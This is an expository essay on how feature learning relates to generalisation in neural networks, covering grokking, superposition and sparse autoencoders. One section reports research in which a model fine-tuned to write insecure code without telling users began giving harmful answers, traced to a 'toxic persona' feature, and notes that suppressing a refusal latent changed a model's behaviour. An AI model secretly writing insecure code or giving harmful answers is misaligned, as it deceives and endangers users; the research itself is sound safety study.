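Fully connected networks generalise worse on images when they learn features. Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, trace this to the sparse representation that feature learning can produce. In lazy training, the units keep their random directions, which cover the whole input space, so their combined output is smooth. Feature learning gathers the units into fewer directions. This helps when the label depends on only a few directions, but when the label varies smoothly along directions that a few units cannot cover, the output is rougher than the target and the error is larger. With relu units, the roughness consists of creases where a unit's weighted sum crosses zero. Petrini and colleagues expect learned features to hurt with smooth nonlinearities too, but not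 to change how fast the error falls as data are added.

The clearest example is a target function that equals 1 everywhere on a sphere. For ReLU units and five-dimensional inputs, Petrini and colleagues predict that ten times as much training data will reduce the squared error by a factor of about 316 in lazy training and about 56 with feature learning. Their experiments agreed with the predicted rates.

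For photographs, the smooth directions are probably slight distortions of the image, which rarely change the class. On three standard datasets, the lazy networks were less sensitive than the feature-learning networks to distortions that moved each pixel by about one position. The feature-learning networks had usefully learned to ignore pixels at the edge of the picture, but the loss of smoothness outweighed this benefit. In modern convolutional networks, however, learning features makes the output more stable under distortions, and Petrini and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

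A feature may also be excellent on the training data and useless elsewhere. In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) wrote the correct label into the first ten pixels of each MNIST training image and a random label into the same pixels of each test image. When they trained all the layers, the network relied on those ten pixels and did badly on the test. When they trained only the last layer, the network used the whole image and did better. The ten pixels would have been a perfect feature on new images made like the training ones, so this is not a failure of generalisation in the usual sense.

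*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) gives an example in which a fixed kernel generalises to new tasks. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its input. In the paper's simplified version, each input contains several pairs (x_i, y_i) that follow a linear rule y = β·x plus noise, and one more x whose y the learner must predict. Each training input uses one of a small number of rules, 16 in the main illustration, and the test inputs use new rules.

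The best strategy on the training inputs is to guess which of the 16 rules is in force, but this fails on new rules, where the best strategy is to estimate β from the pairs at hand. A crude estimate is the sum of y_i·x_i, which gives the prediction Σ y_i (x_i·x). When expanded, this is a sum of products of three numbers from the input, so it is a polynomial of degree three. Kernels of the kind studied learn low-degree polynomials first. As the training set grows, the kernel learns the average rule, then something close to the degree-three estimate, and only later the complicated function that identifies the 16 rules. Its error on new rules therefore falls and then rises again. The theory matched experiments with up to 50,000 training inputs.

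This result favours the simplicity account. The kernel generalises because it has not yet reached the more complex solution that fits the training rules best. Turnbull and Simon add that feature learning lets a model generalise in the same way, but more efficiently. They also trained transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Unlike the kernel, transformers learn features. With the same number of training rules, they memorised much later when the rules lacked the finer statistical irregularities that memorisation depends on, according to the kernel theory.

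### The amount of feature learning and its usefulness

If learned features cause good generalisation, one might expect networks that change their features more to generalise better. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested this. They first needed a measure of how useful the learned features are, and defined the feature-learning gap for m training examples as

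gap(m) = test error of the network's tangent kernel − test error of the network

where both learn from the same m examples.

One of their tasks was a staircase function of 30 binary inputs, with eight terms ranging from a single coordinate to a product of seven. Up to about 1,000 examples, a fully connected network with four hidden layers and its kernel did about equally badly. Beyond that, the network's error dropped to a small fraction of the kernel's. There are 2,035,800 ways to choose seven coordinates out of 30, so by the counting argument for fixed kernels, a kernel would need about a million examples to capture half of the last term on average. The results were similar for polynomials of three hidden directions in 20 dimensions.

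On CIFAR-10, the kernel of a wide residual network performed about as well as the network itself with up to about 10,000 training examples. Göring and colleagues attribute this to how well the kernel suits photographs. Convolutional kernels favour smooth, local patterns, which account for much of the difference between classes in photographs. The kernel's built-in biases help little on the staircase function.

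They then took up the measures that theorists use for the amount of feature learning, which fall into three families:

- **Movement of the tangent kernel.** The measure is 1 minus the similarity between the kernel before and after training.
- **Concentration in the last hidden layer.** The layer's activations break down into patterns, ordered by strength. The measure is the number of leading patterns needed to reproduce 95% of the function the network has learned. A small number means strong feature learning, and neural collapse is the extreme case.
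- **Sharing of dimensions.** These measures come from work on superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. One of them gives the share of a dimension that each training example has to itself. An example whose activations overlap with no others scores 1, and ten examples with identical activations score 1/10 each.

For each family, Göring and colleagues trained networks on true labels and on shuffled ones. No network can generalise from shuffled labels, so a measure that tracks useful features should give different values in the two cases.

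On CIFAR-10, the movement of the tangent kernel did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones. On the staircase function, the kernel moved further for true labels with about 3,000 examples or more, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and hardly changed the test error. Concentration in the last layer did not distinguish them either, on either task. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels needed about as few patterns as networks that had learned the real task, just as neural collapse can occur on random labels. The sharing of dimensions among examples also looked the same for both kinds of label on the staircase function.

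Göring and colleagues presented this work at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, as *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*. Their experiments show that the amount of change in a representation does not reveal whether the change is useful. Memorising shuffled labels also takes a large change, because the network has to group images that have nothing in common. All of these measures record how far the representation moved or how compact it became, without reference to the real task. Despite the paper's title, the experiments do not show that features are irrelevant, and the feature-learning gap on the staircase function is strong evidence that they matter.

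An appendix to the work supports this reading. Göring and colleagues changed the last-layer measure to count the leading patterns needed to reproduce the target function, instead of the function the network had learned. The changed measure followed the test error closely as the training set grew.

When the task and the true labels stay the same, more feature learning often goes with higher accuracy. Nam and colleagues measure feature learning without using labels or accuracy, by comparing the last hidden layer with the network's output. Their measure equals 0 when the layer keeps no more directions than the output needs. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using three step sizes. Test accuracy was 66.3%, 78.3% and 74.5%, and the measure was 0.053, 0.025 and 0.039 respectively, so the most accurate network also had the most compact representation.

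However, *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) found that very strong feature learning harmed generalisation across all the datasets and architectures tested. An intermediate strength worked best, but the exact optimum depended on the data.

### Good features by what standard?

Suppose two networks with the same architecture fit the same training set, but only one does well on new data. Saying that this network has better features does not explain its success if that success is the only evidence for them. The feature-learning gap has the same weakness because it is a difference between two test errors. It can show that a network generalises better than its kernel, but it cannot explain why.

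The claim that better features cause better generalisation is circular unless researchers can identify the good features without looking at test error. It becomes much stronger if they can also change those features and predict the effect on test error. Some of the artificial tasks allow independent identification because the researchers know the good features before training begins. These are the teacher's weight directions in Chizat and colleagues' teacher-student experiments, and the groups of synonyms in the random hierarchy model. The check against the target function in Göring and colleagues' appendix also uses an outside standard, but it requires knowing the target already.

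Vyas and colleagues intervened by moving learned features into a learner that could not make its own, but their only evidence that these features were good was the accuracy they gave. This problem is hard to avoid with photographs, since nobody can write down the right features for telling dogs from horses. It is easier to avoid in modular arithmetic, where people can write down the right features.

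### Grokking as a controlled case

Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after division by 97, so 90 + 10 gives 3. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small transformer on tables of such operations. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. For division modulo 97, they trained on half of the table and tested on the other half. The network got nearly all the training half right in under 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do the same on the test half.

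This delay makes for an unusually clean comparison, because the architecture and training data are the same before and after, and training accuracy is perfect both times. In Nam and colleagues' version, a two-layer transformer had memorised the training data by step 200, with 100% training accuracy but 5.2% test accuracy. By step 3,000 it had generalised, with 99.8% test accuracy. The last layer's representation became much more compact over the same period, with their measure of it falling from 0.51 to 0.11.

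Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. Theirs had one layer and learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs. It turned each number a into the values cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a few frequencies w, each a multiple of 2π/113. In effect, it placed the numbers around a circle. It then combined the values for a and b using the identities

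cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gave each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

A smaller modulus shows the method at work. To add 5 and 4 modulo 7, take w = 2π/7. Then cos(5w) = −0.223, sin(5w) = −0.975, cos(4w) = −0.901 and sin(4w) = −0.434. The first identity gives 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.222, and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. Up to rounding, these are the cosine and sine of 2w, so the circle has turned 9 into 2 without any separate step for the remainder. The scores for the seven possible answers are:

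| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(w(9 − c)) | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With a modulus of 113 and only the lowest frequency, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is too close to separate them reliably. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 2π/113). The five cosines sum to 5 for the correct answer and about −2 for its neighbours.

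To check that the network relied on these waves, the researchers removed one frequency at a time from its output. Performance worsened only when they removed one of the five. They also tracked the five frequencies through training and found that the network's dependence on them grew steadily while its test performance was still poor. The sudden improvement came later, as the network lost its remaining memorised answers.

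These features can be identified independently of test error, because the two identities imply that they give the right sum for every pair, including pairs outside the training set. The features also began to form before they affected the test results. A supporter of the simplicity account can accept all of this and add that the wave solution is simpler than a memorised table. Nanda and colleagues trained with a penalty on large weights, which favours the simpler solution, so grokking under such a penalty does not settle which account is right.

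In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer to fit a polynomial using plain gradient descent without the penalty, and it still grokked. On their account, the network first fits the training data as its starting kernel would, using features poorly suited to the task, and begins to generalise only when those features change. They predict a long delay if the starting kernel matches the target poorly, training is lazy at first, and the training set is large enough for good features to emerge but too small for the starting ones to succeed. They could lengthen or shorten the delay by changing the output multiplier that Chizat and colleagues had used to make training lazy.

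### Imposing the features

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues showed in 2025 that the same delay, known as grokking, appears when recursive feature machines learn modular arithmetic. These are the kernel methods that reweight the directions of the input after each fit. They fit the training set exactly in every round, so a later rise in test accuracy must come from the reweighting. The learned weighting matrix consists of blocks in which each row is a shifted copy of the row above. The eigenvectors of these blocks are sine and cosine waves, so the machine learns much the same features as the transformer, without a network or gradient descent.

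*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) then investigates what determines whether these features appear. Addition modulo 61 has 3,721 pairs (a, b). After training on a random half of them, the machine answered all the others correctly. When it was trained instead on every pair except the 61 doubles (a, a), it got every double wrong, despite having almost twice as many examples.

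The symmetries of addition explain this result. Swapping a and b leaves the sum unchanged, and so does adding a number to a while subtracting it from b. In the training set without doubles, every pair (a, b) appears together with (b, a), and the matrix that the machine learned from this set encoded the swap and little else. Swapping the numbers in a double gives the same double, so the swap can't be used to get its sum from any training pair.

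Moving a single random pair from the training set to the test set broke this pattern, raising test accuracy from 0% to 98% with a Gaussian kernel. Moving any number of pairs together with their mirror images did not help. A quadratic kernel needed more random moves, reaching 62% after 100 and 91% after 200. Neither the size of the training set nor the fit to it can explain why the machine generalised better from slightly less data.

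This shows only that the data affect both the features and the test accuracy. To test the effect of the features themselves, Tomàs and colleagues set them by hand at the start. They gave a machine the matrix that encodes only the swap and trained it on a random half of the pairs for addition modulo 29. They predicted that it would answer a test pair correctly only if that pair's mirror image was in the training set, and this was right for every test pair.

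The opposite intervention also worked. The researchers again trained the machine on the set without doubles, but started it with a matrix for a different symmetry, such as the one that takes (a, b) to (b − 1, a + 1). This symmetry maps the double (5, 5) to (4, 6), a training pair with the same sum. Test accuracy on the doubles rose from 0% to 100%.

In these experiments the researchers chose the features on mathematical grounds and imposed them, and the test results changed with the features while the training data stayed the same. This is the most direct evidence that better features cause better generalisation, but it comes from a kernel machine on a task that its symmetries describe completely. Tomàs and colleagues point out that symmetries don't fully describe most datasets.

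### Changing a feature in a large language model

Researchers have no complete list of the correct features for a large language model, but they can still change a feature and observe the effect. The best-known case builds on a finding from early 2025. *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley and colleagues, reported that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code, without telling the user, also made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The model had generalised from a narrow task to very different inputs, but in an unwanted way.

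Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the features behind this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They searched for directions that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data, then added or subtracted them to see which affected the model's behaviour.

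The direction with the strongest influence was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model's activations produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model's activations made such answers less common. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

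This suggests how training on a narrow set of examples can change a model's behaviour more widely. The model already had a feature for a certain kind of character, and strengthening that feature was an easy way to fit the bad examples. Because the model uses the same feature for many other inputs, its behaviour changed on those too. The argument Bengio and colleagues gave in 2012 for why learned features help a network generalise also explains this harmful case.

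The direction can be interpreted from the texts that activate it, without using the fine-tuned model's answers. But the researchers picked it from many candidates because of its effect on those answers, so the identification is only partly independent. Adding or subtracting a direction in a finished model shows that the feature controls behaviour, but not that it shaped what the model learned during fine-tuning.

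Casademunt, Juang and colleagues filled this gap in 2025 with concept ablation fine-tuning. They chose directions whose meaning seemed unwanted and removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so that the model had to learn the task from the same data without them. On the insecure-code task, the resulting models gave about a tenth as many harmful answers as models fine-tuned without the ablation, and did as well on the code itself. Two models could therefore do equally well on the task they trained on but differ widely elsewhere, depending on which features they could use while learning it. These differences appear on inputs far from the fine-tuning data, so the result does not explain why an image classifier does well on new photographs from the same source.

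## The case that features are hidden because they share directions

The OpenAI researchers who found the "toxic persona" feature searched directions in the model's activations rather than individual neurons. Reading neurons one at a time would be simpler, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that some neurons in image classifiers have one clear meaning, such as those that respond to curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

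Their explanation, superposition, has been the leading account of opacity since 2022. It holds that the features are meaningful, but that a layer stores more of them than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap and each neuron takes part in many features at once. If they are right, a layer looks incoherent mainly because people inspect it along the wrong directions. (Other researchers have since used superposition to explain why wider language models reach a lower loss.)

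A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. Reading one feature along its direction therefore also picks up a little of every other active feature. This interference stays small as long as few features are active at once, which is plausible for text, since a recipe is unlikely to activate features for chess, tax law or DNA.

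### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built a very small network in which superposition could occur. Its input is a list f of artificial features. The researchers choose how often each feature is zero and how heavily errors on it count. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, h = Wf, and is trained to restore the original as relu(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature.

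With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the result depended on how sparse the features were:

| Share of inputs on which a feature is zero | What the trained network stores |
|---|---|
| 0% | the two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% | the four most important, as two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% | all five, as a regular pentagon |

Larger versions produced triangles and tetrahedra as well. To describe these shapes, Elhage and colleagues calculate the share of a dimension that each feature has to itself:

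share of feature i = ‖wi‖⁴ / Σj (wi·wj)²

The share is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others, 1/2 for each of two features pointing in opposite directions, 2/3 for each feature in a triangle and 2/5 for each in a pentagon. Göring and colleagues later applied the same kind of measure to training examples.

The triangle shows how the relu helps. Three directions in a plane, 120° apart, have pairwise inner products of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the readout before the relu is (1, −1/2, −1/2). The relu sets the two negative numbers to zero, which recovers all three feature values exactly. If all three features are active with value 1, their directions add up to zero. The network then has the same activations as when no features are active, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

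Sparsity makes sharing worthwhile because it makes such collisions rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a more exact condition that Scherlis and colleagues derived in 2022 for a related model with a quadratic loss. In that model, sharing a dimension can help only if E[f⁴]/E[f²]², which is larger for sparser features, exceeds 3, its value for a normal distribution. The shapes also depend on the set-up, and correlated features can form clusters or rings instead of polygons. Elhage and colleagues write that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

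### Two features in one dimension

Whether a feature counts as readable depends on the readout. Shi and colleagues show this with two independent features that each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores both in a single number:

h = f1 − f2

A linear readout estimates f1 as a constant plus a multiple of h. Each feature has variance v = p(1 − p), so h has variance 2v, and its covariance with f1 is v. The best linear readout therefore explains v²/(v · 2v) = 1/2 of the variance of f1, and likewise of f2, however rare the features are.

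A relu readout estimates f1 as relu(h) and f2 as relu(−h). It is correct when at most one feature is active. When both are active, h is zero, so both estimates are zero. This happens with probability p², so the unexplained share of each feature's variance is p²/(p(1 − p)) = p/(1 − p).

| p | Unexplained by the best linear readout | Unexplained by the relu readout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 25% |
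| 0.1 | 50% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 0.1% |

Sharing also beats storing one feature and dropping the other whenever p is below 1/3. If h holds only f1 and the readout always outputs the average of f2, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), or 0.0099 at p = 0.01. The shared code has a total error of 2p², or 0.0002.

To test whether a network encodes some property, researchers often fit a linear readout, called a linear probe, to its activations using labelled examples. In this example, a probe would miss half of each feature, although a following layer of relus could recover nearly all of it. A poor probe score therefore doesn't prove that a feature is absent.

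### How wide a layer must be

The number of dimensions required, d, depends on the total number of features, m, and on how many can be active at once, k. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how large d must be for one fixed linear map to read every feature to within an error ε, whichever k features are active.

An upper limit follows from a short calculation. Each active feature disturbs the readout of another by at most their overlap, so k active features disturb it by at most k times the largest overlap. It is enough to keep every overlap below ε/k. Among m random directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap is about √(log m / d), up to a constant. Setting this equal to ε/k gives

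d ≈ k² log m / ε²

Garg and colleagues also prove that no other choice of directions does much better, even if the readout directions differ from the storage directions. The width must grow at least in proportion to (k²/log k) · log(m/k), where k is the number of features active at once and m is the total number. This bound grows nearly quadratically with k but only logarithmically with m.

Sparse optimisation needs much less width than the linear map. For each input, it finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activations. With suitable directions, this recovers all the values exactly at a width of about k log(m/k), which is roughly linear in k. For a million features with 10 active, and ignoring constants, the formulas give about 1,400 dimensions for the linear map and 115 for sparse optimisation. With 20 active,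 they give about 5,500 and 216. Going from a million features to a billion, with 10 active, raises the linear map's width only from about 1,400 to 2,100.

The quadratic growth comes from requiring the guarantee to cover every combination of active features. Vompa (2026) proves in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that for any one given combination, a linear readout succeeds with high probability at a width of about k log m. Random directions have overlaps with random signs, so k overlaps typically add up to √k times the size of one, not k times. Vompa argues that this setting is closer to how networks normally operate.

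A network needs more width to compute new features than to store existing ones. A layer of width d can store a number of features that grows exponentially with d. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 theorem by Adler and Shavit about networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of rules of the form "x and y". With a fixed depth and a fixed number of bits per weight, such a network of width d can compute at most about d²/log d rules, which is still far more than d.

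### Overlapping features and rotated ones

These theorems show that superposition is possible and useful, not that a given trained network uses it. Polysemantic neurons don't show that either. Suppose two neurons store two features at right angles, but turned by 45° from the neurons' own axes:

neuron 1 = (f1 − f2)/√2

neuron 2 = (f1 + f2)/√2

Both neurons respond to both features, but the layer loses no information. Adding the two activations and dividing by √2 gives exactly f1, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2 gives f2. This works no matter how often the features are active. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the features' directions, which must overlap, and require that some readout still recover each feature. A rotation changes what every neuron responds to but not the angles between the features.

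Neurons can become polysemantic even when a layer has more than enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that random starting weights can place several features on the same neuron, and that regularisation can keep them there.

The evidence from trained language models is more suggestive than direct. In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in early layers that respond to a particular compound word and also to unrelated word sequences. For one compound, the summed activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other sequences they observed. Superposition would produce this pattern, but they did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons, so it is still possible to argue that researchers have misdiagnosed superposition.

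### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is the obstacle, then reading a network means finding the directions of its features, and nobody has a list of them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which also turned up the "toxic persona" feature, estimate them from the activations alone. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, record the activations x of one layer, and train the autoencoder to rebuild them:

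zi = relu(ei·x + bi)

x̂ = c + Σ zi di

The units zi are latents, and there are usually many times more of them than x has dimensions. Each latent has a direction di, and the set of directions is the dictionary. In a standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zi ‖di‖

The first term favours accurate reconstruction. The second penalises every active latent, so that only a few are active on any one input. The penalty includes the length ‖di‖ because training could otherwise avoid it by making zi tiny and di very long. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents.

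Training uses no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each direction stands for. People can read the texts that activate a latent most strongly, but when there are millions of latents, a language model does most of the reading. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed a model up to 15 such texts and asked for a short description. They then gave another copy of the model the description and 100 new texts, half of which activated the latent, and asked it to guess which ones did. The share of correct guesses is the latent's interpretability score.

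### Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers at Anthropic first found readable latents in a one-layer language model. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized production model. They used activations from halfway through the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

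They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. About 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. This left about 12 million latents in use in the largest SAE.

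One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text. Others responded to the same idea in several languages, or to abstract concepts such as sarcasm, errors in code, flattery and deception. When Templeton and colleagues changed the values of latents while the model ran, its output changed in line with the latents' labels. They warned against concluding too much from a latent for deception, since a model can represent lies without telling them.

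These causal tests were demonstrations on selected examples, and the researchers tuned the strength of each change by hand. Shi and colleagues describe a later Anthropic test that gives a firmer measurement. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but got only 48.1% right when the prompt also expressed a harmful intent. Suppressing one latent associated with refusals raised accuracy to 93%. The test did not measure what else this change affected.

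### What the dictionaries leave out or divide wrongly

SAEs also fail in several well-documented ways. A failure could mean that networks don't store features as the theory of superposition assumes, or only that SAEs are bad at finding them.

The most obvious problem is the part of the activations that an SAE does not rebuild. Larger dictionaries reduce it, but with diminishing returns. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance in 2025 as

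0.186 + 2.708 · N^(−0.317)

for N latents. This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. It never falls below 18.6%, though that floor is an extrapolation. Explanations of behaviour have gaps too. With a related tool, Anthropic's researchers judged that they got a satisfying account of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Part of the remainder comes from the tool itself, since dead latents contribute nothing and the sparsity penalty pushes all values down. But some of it may be structure that a sparse sum of single directions describes badly. Engels and colleagues also found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles, each spanning two dimensions. This is evidence against the assumption, common in the theory of superposition, that every feature is a single direction, though some researchers reply that such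 a circle can also arise from compressing a dozen correlated one-directional features. Even if some features need two dimensions, those with a single direction could still overlap.

Larger SAEs also split features, replacing one latent with several narrower ones. Makelov and colleagues generated artificial data from two clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two. So when a larger SAE splits one latent into ten, the network doesn't necessarily contain ten finer features.

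In absorption, a latent stays inactive on some inputs that should activate it. Suppose one feature stands for words that begin with S and another for the word "short", with directions w1 and w2 of length 1 at right angles. The activation for "short" is w1 + w2. A faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature, and both are active on this word, so the sparsity penalty is 2. A dictionary can also give the "short" latent the direction w1 + w2 and leave the S latent inactive on that word. This reconstructs the activation just as exactly, but the penalty is only √2, or about 1.41.

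Chanin and colleagues, who described the effect, found it in an SAE for the smaller Gemma 2 2B. The latent for words beginning with S did not respond to "short", and a latent specific to that word represented its first letter instead. Removing this latent lowered the score of the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6 points, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

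Splitting and absorption aren't evidence against superposition. Both arise from the SAE's training objective, and the features in the absorption example don't overlap. Defenders of SAEs can also point to designs that reduce absorption. In the Matryoshka design, the first latents in the dictionary must reconstruct the activations on their own, so they can't depend on more specialised latents further down to cover some cases. On the first-letter task, this cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 but reduced explained variance by two percentage points.

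SAEs trained on the same data can also learn different features when only the random seed changes, as Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025. The overlap varies. In one pair of small dictionaries, 94% of the latents in the first had a counterpart in the second with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found in 2026 that the latents that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The latents that don't recur had weak effects and responded mostly to rare surface patterns, but as a group they covered much the same directions in every run.

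This instability is a problem for anyone who treats an SAE's latents as the set of features the network uses. It is little evidence for or against superposition, because superposition doesn't imply that the directions can be recovered from activations alone.

### Practical tasks

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and made further research on them a lower priority. That year Kantamneni and colleagues, including two of the team's researchers, tested whether SAEs help to detect a named concept when the data are scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or drawn from a different source. Probes built on SAE latents beat ordinary linear probes on some datasets, but did worse on average in all four situations.

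Wu and colleagues found a similar gap in steering, which means changing activations so that the output involves a chosen concept. They scored each method from 0 to 2 for whether the concept appeared, whether the text was fluent and whether it followed the instructions. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Adding the difference between the average activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and steering with SAE latents scored 0.165.

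These results count against SAEs as a tool for concepts that people can name beforehand, but they are not evidence against superposition. The successful linear probes are directions in the activations, which fits the theory but doesn't show that the directions overlap. It is also possible that an SAE's latents match the network's features well, but that these features differ from the concepts people choose to test.

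Defenders reply that the choice of latents matters. When Jørgensen and Hansen selected latents with a supervised method instead of the steering benchmark's automatic labels, SAE steering came close to a standard fine-tuning method, though it still scored below prompting. SAEs can also find features that nobody thought to look for. Marks and colleagues used one to repair a classifier meant to recognise professions but trained on data in which gender revealed the profession. A person read the labels of 67 latents in a small language model and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. The classifier's accuracy on its worst group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while switching off 55 random latents left it unchanged.

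### Dictionaries that stay close to random

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores are evidence that an SAE has learned anything. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B but limited how far the dictionary directions could move from their random starting values. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In another, the directions were fixed. The table shows results for one type of SAE at a middle layer.

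| Directions in the dictionary | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent (chance is 0.5) | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Cosine with start at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Cosine with start at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Fixed at random | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The causal test checks whether one fact in the model's answers can be changed without changing others. For example, the model should now say that Paris is in Japan, but still say that Parisians speak French. Across the SAE types tested, the restricted dictionaries also scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained ones.

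"Close to random" overstates how random the directions are in the 0.80 version, because training can still account for 36% of a direction's squared length at that cosine. When the directions are completely fixed, variance explained and causal editing both get clearly worse. The other parts of the SAE also continue to learn in every version. But detecting a concept with one latent works nearly as well with fixed random directions, so a good score on that test is weak evidence that the SAE has found the network's features.

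*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on language models with random weights often get interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. Readable latents are therefore weaker evidence than they had seemed that networks store readable features in superposition, though this result doesn't show that the features are absent.

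In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built superposition into the data. They generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Because the data contained superposition by design, this failure is evidence only against the SAEs. The directions had no correlations or hierarchy, which real features probably have.

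The benchmarks have faults. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin advises against using two measures in the standard test suite. Shi and colleagues report that one of these measures ranked a dictionary made of true directions, with exact values, below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. More demanding tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a network that had learned chess from lists of moves, where the true board position is always known. They rebuilt the board from the latents with a score of 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on the same architecture with random weights. Linear probes on the trained network reached 0.98, so the network held more information about the board than the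 SAEs recovered.

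## The case that individual neurons are readable

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic studied a small language model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project the same year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, has since changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that flawed architectures and weak tools caused most of the difficulty, and that researchers can read most neurons directly.

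The essay is a self-described informal "working hypothesis", and Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in whether the hypothesis is correct. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks about buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

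### The neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014 that early interpretability researchers studied closely. Its most famous neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and for years was the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape found in both. In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, Gao (高, 2026) adds that foxes' pointed faces and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat also activate the neuron, while balls, wheels and other round things suppress it.

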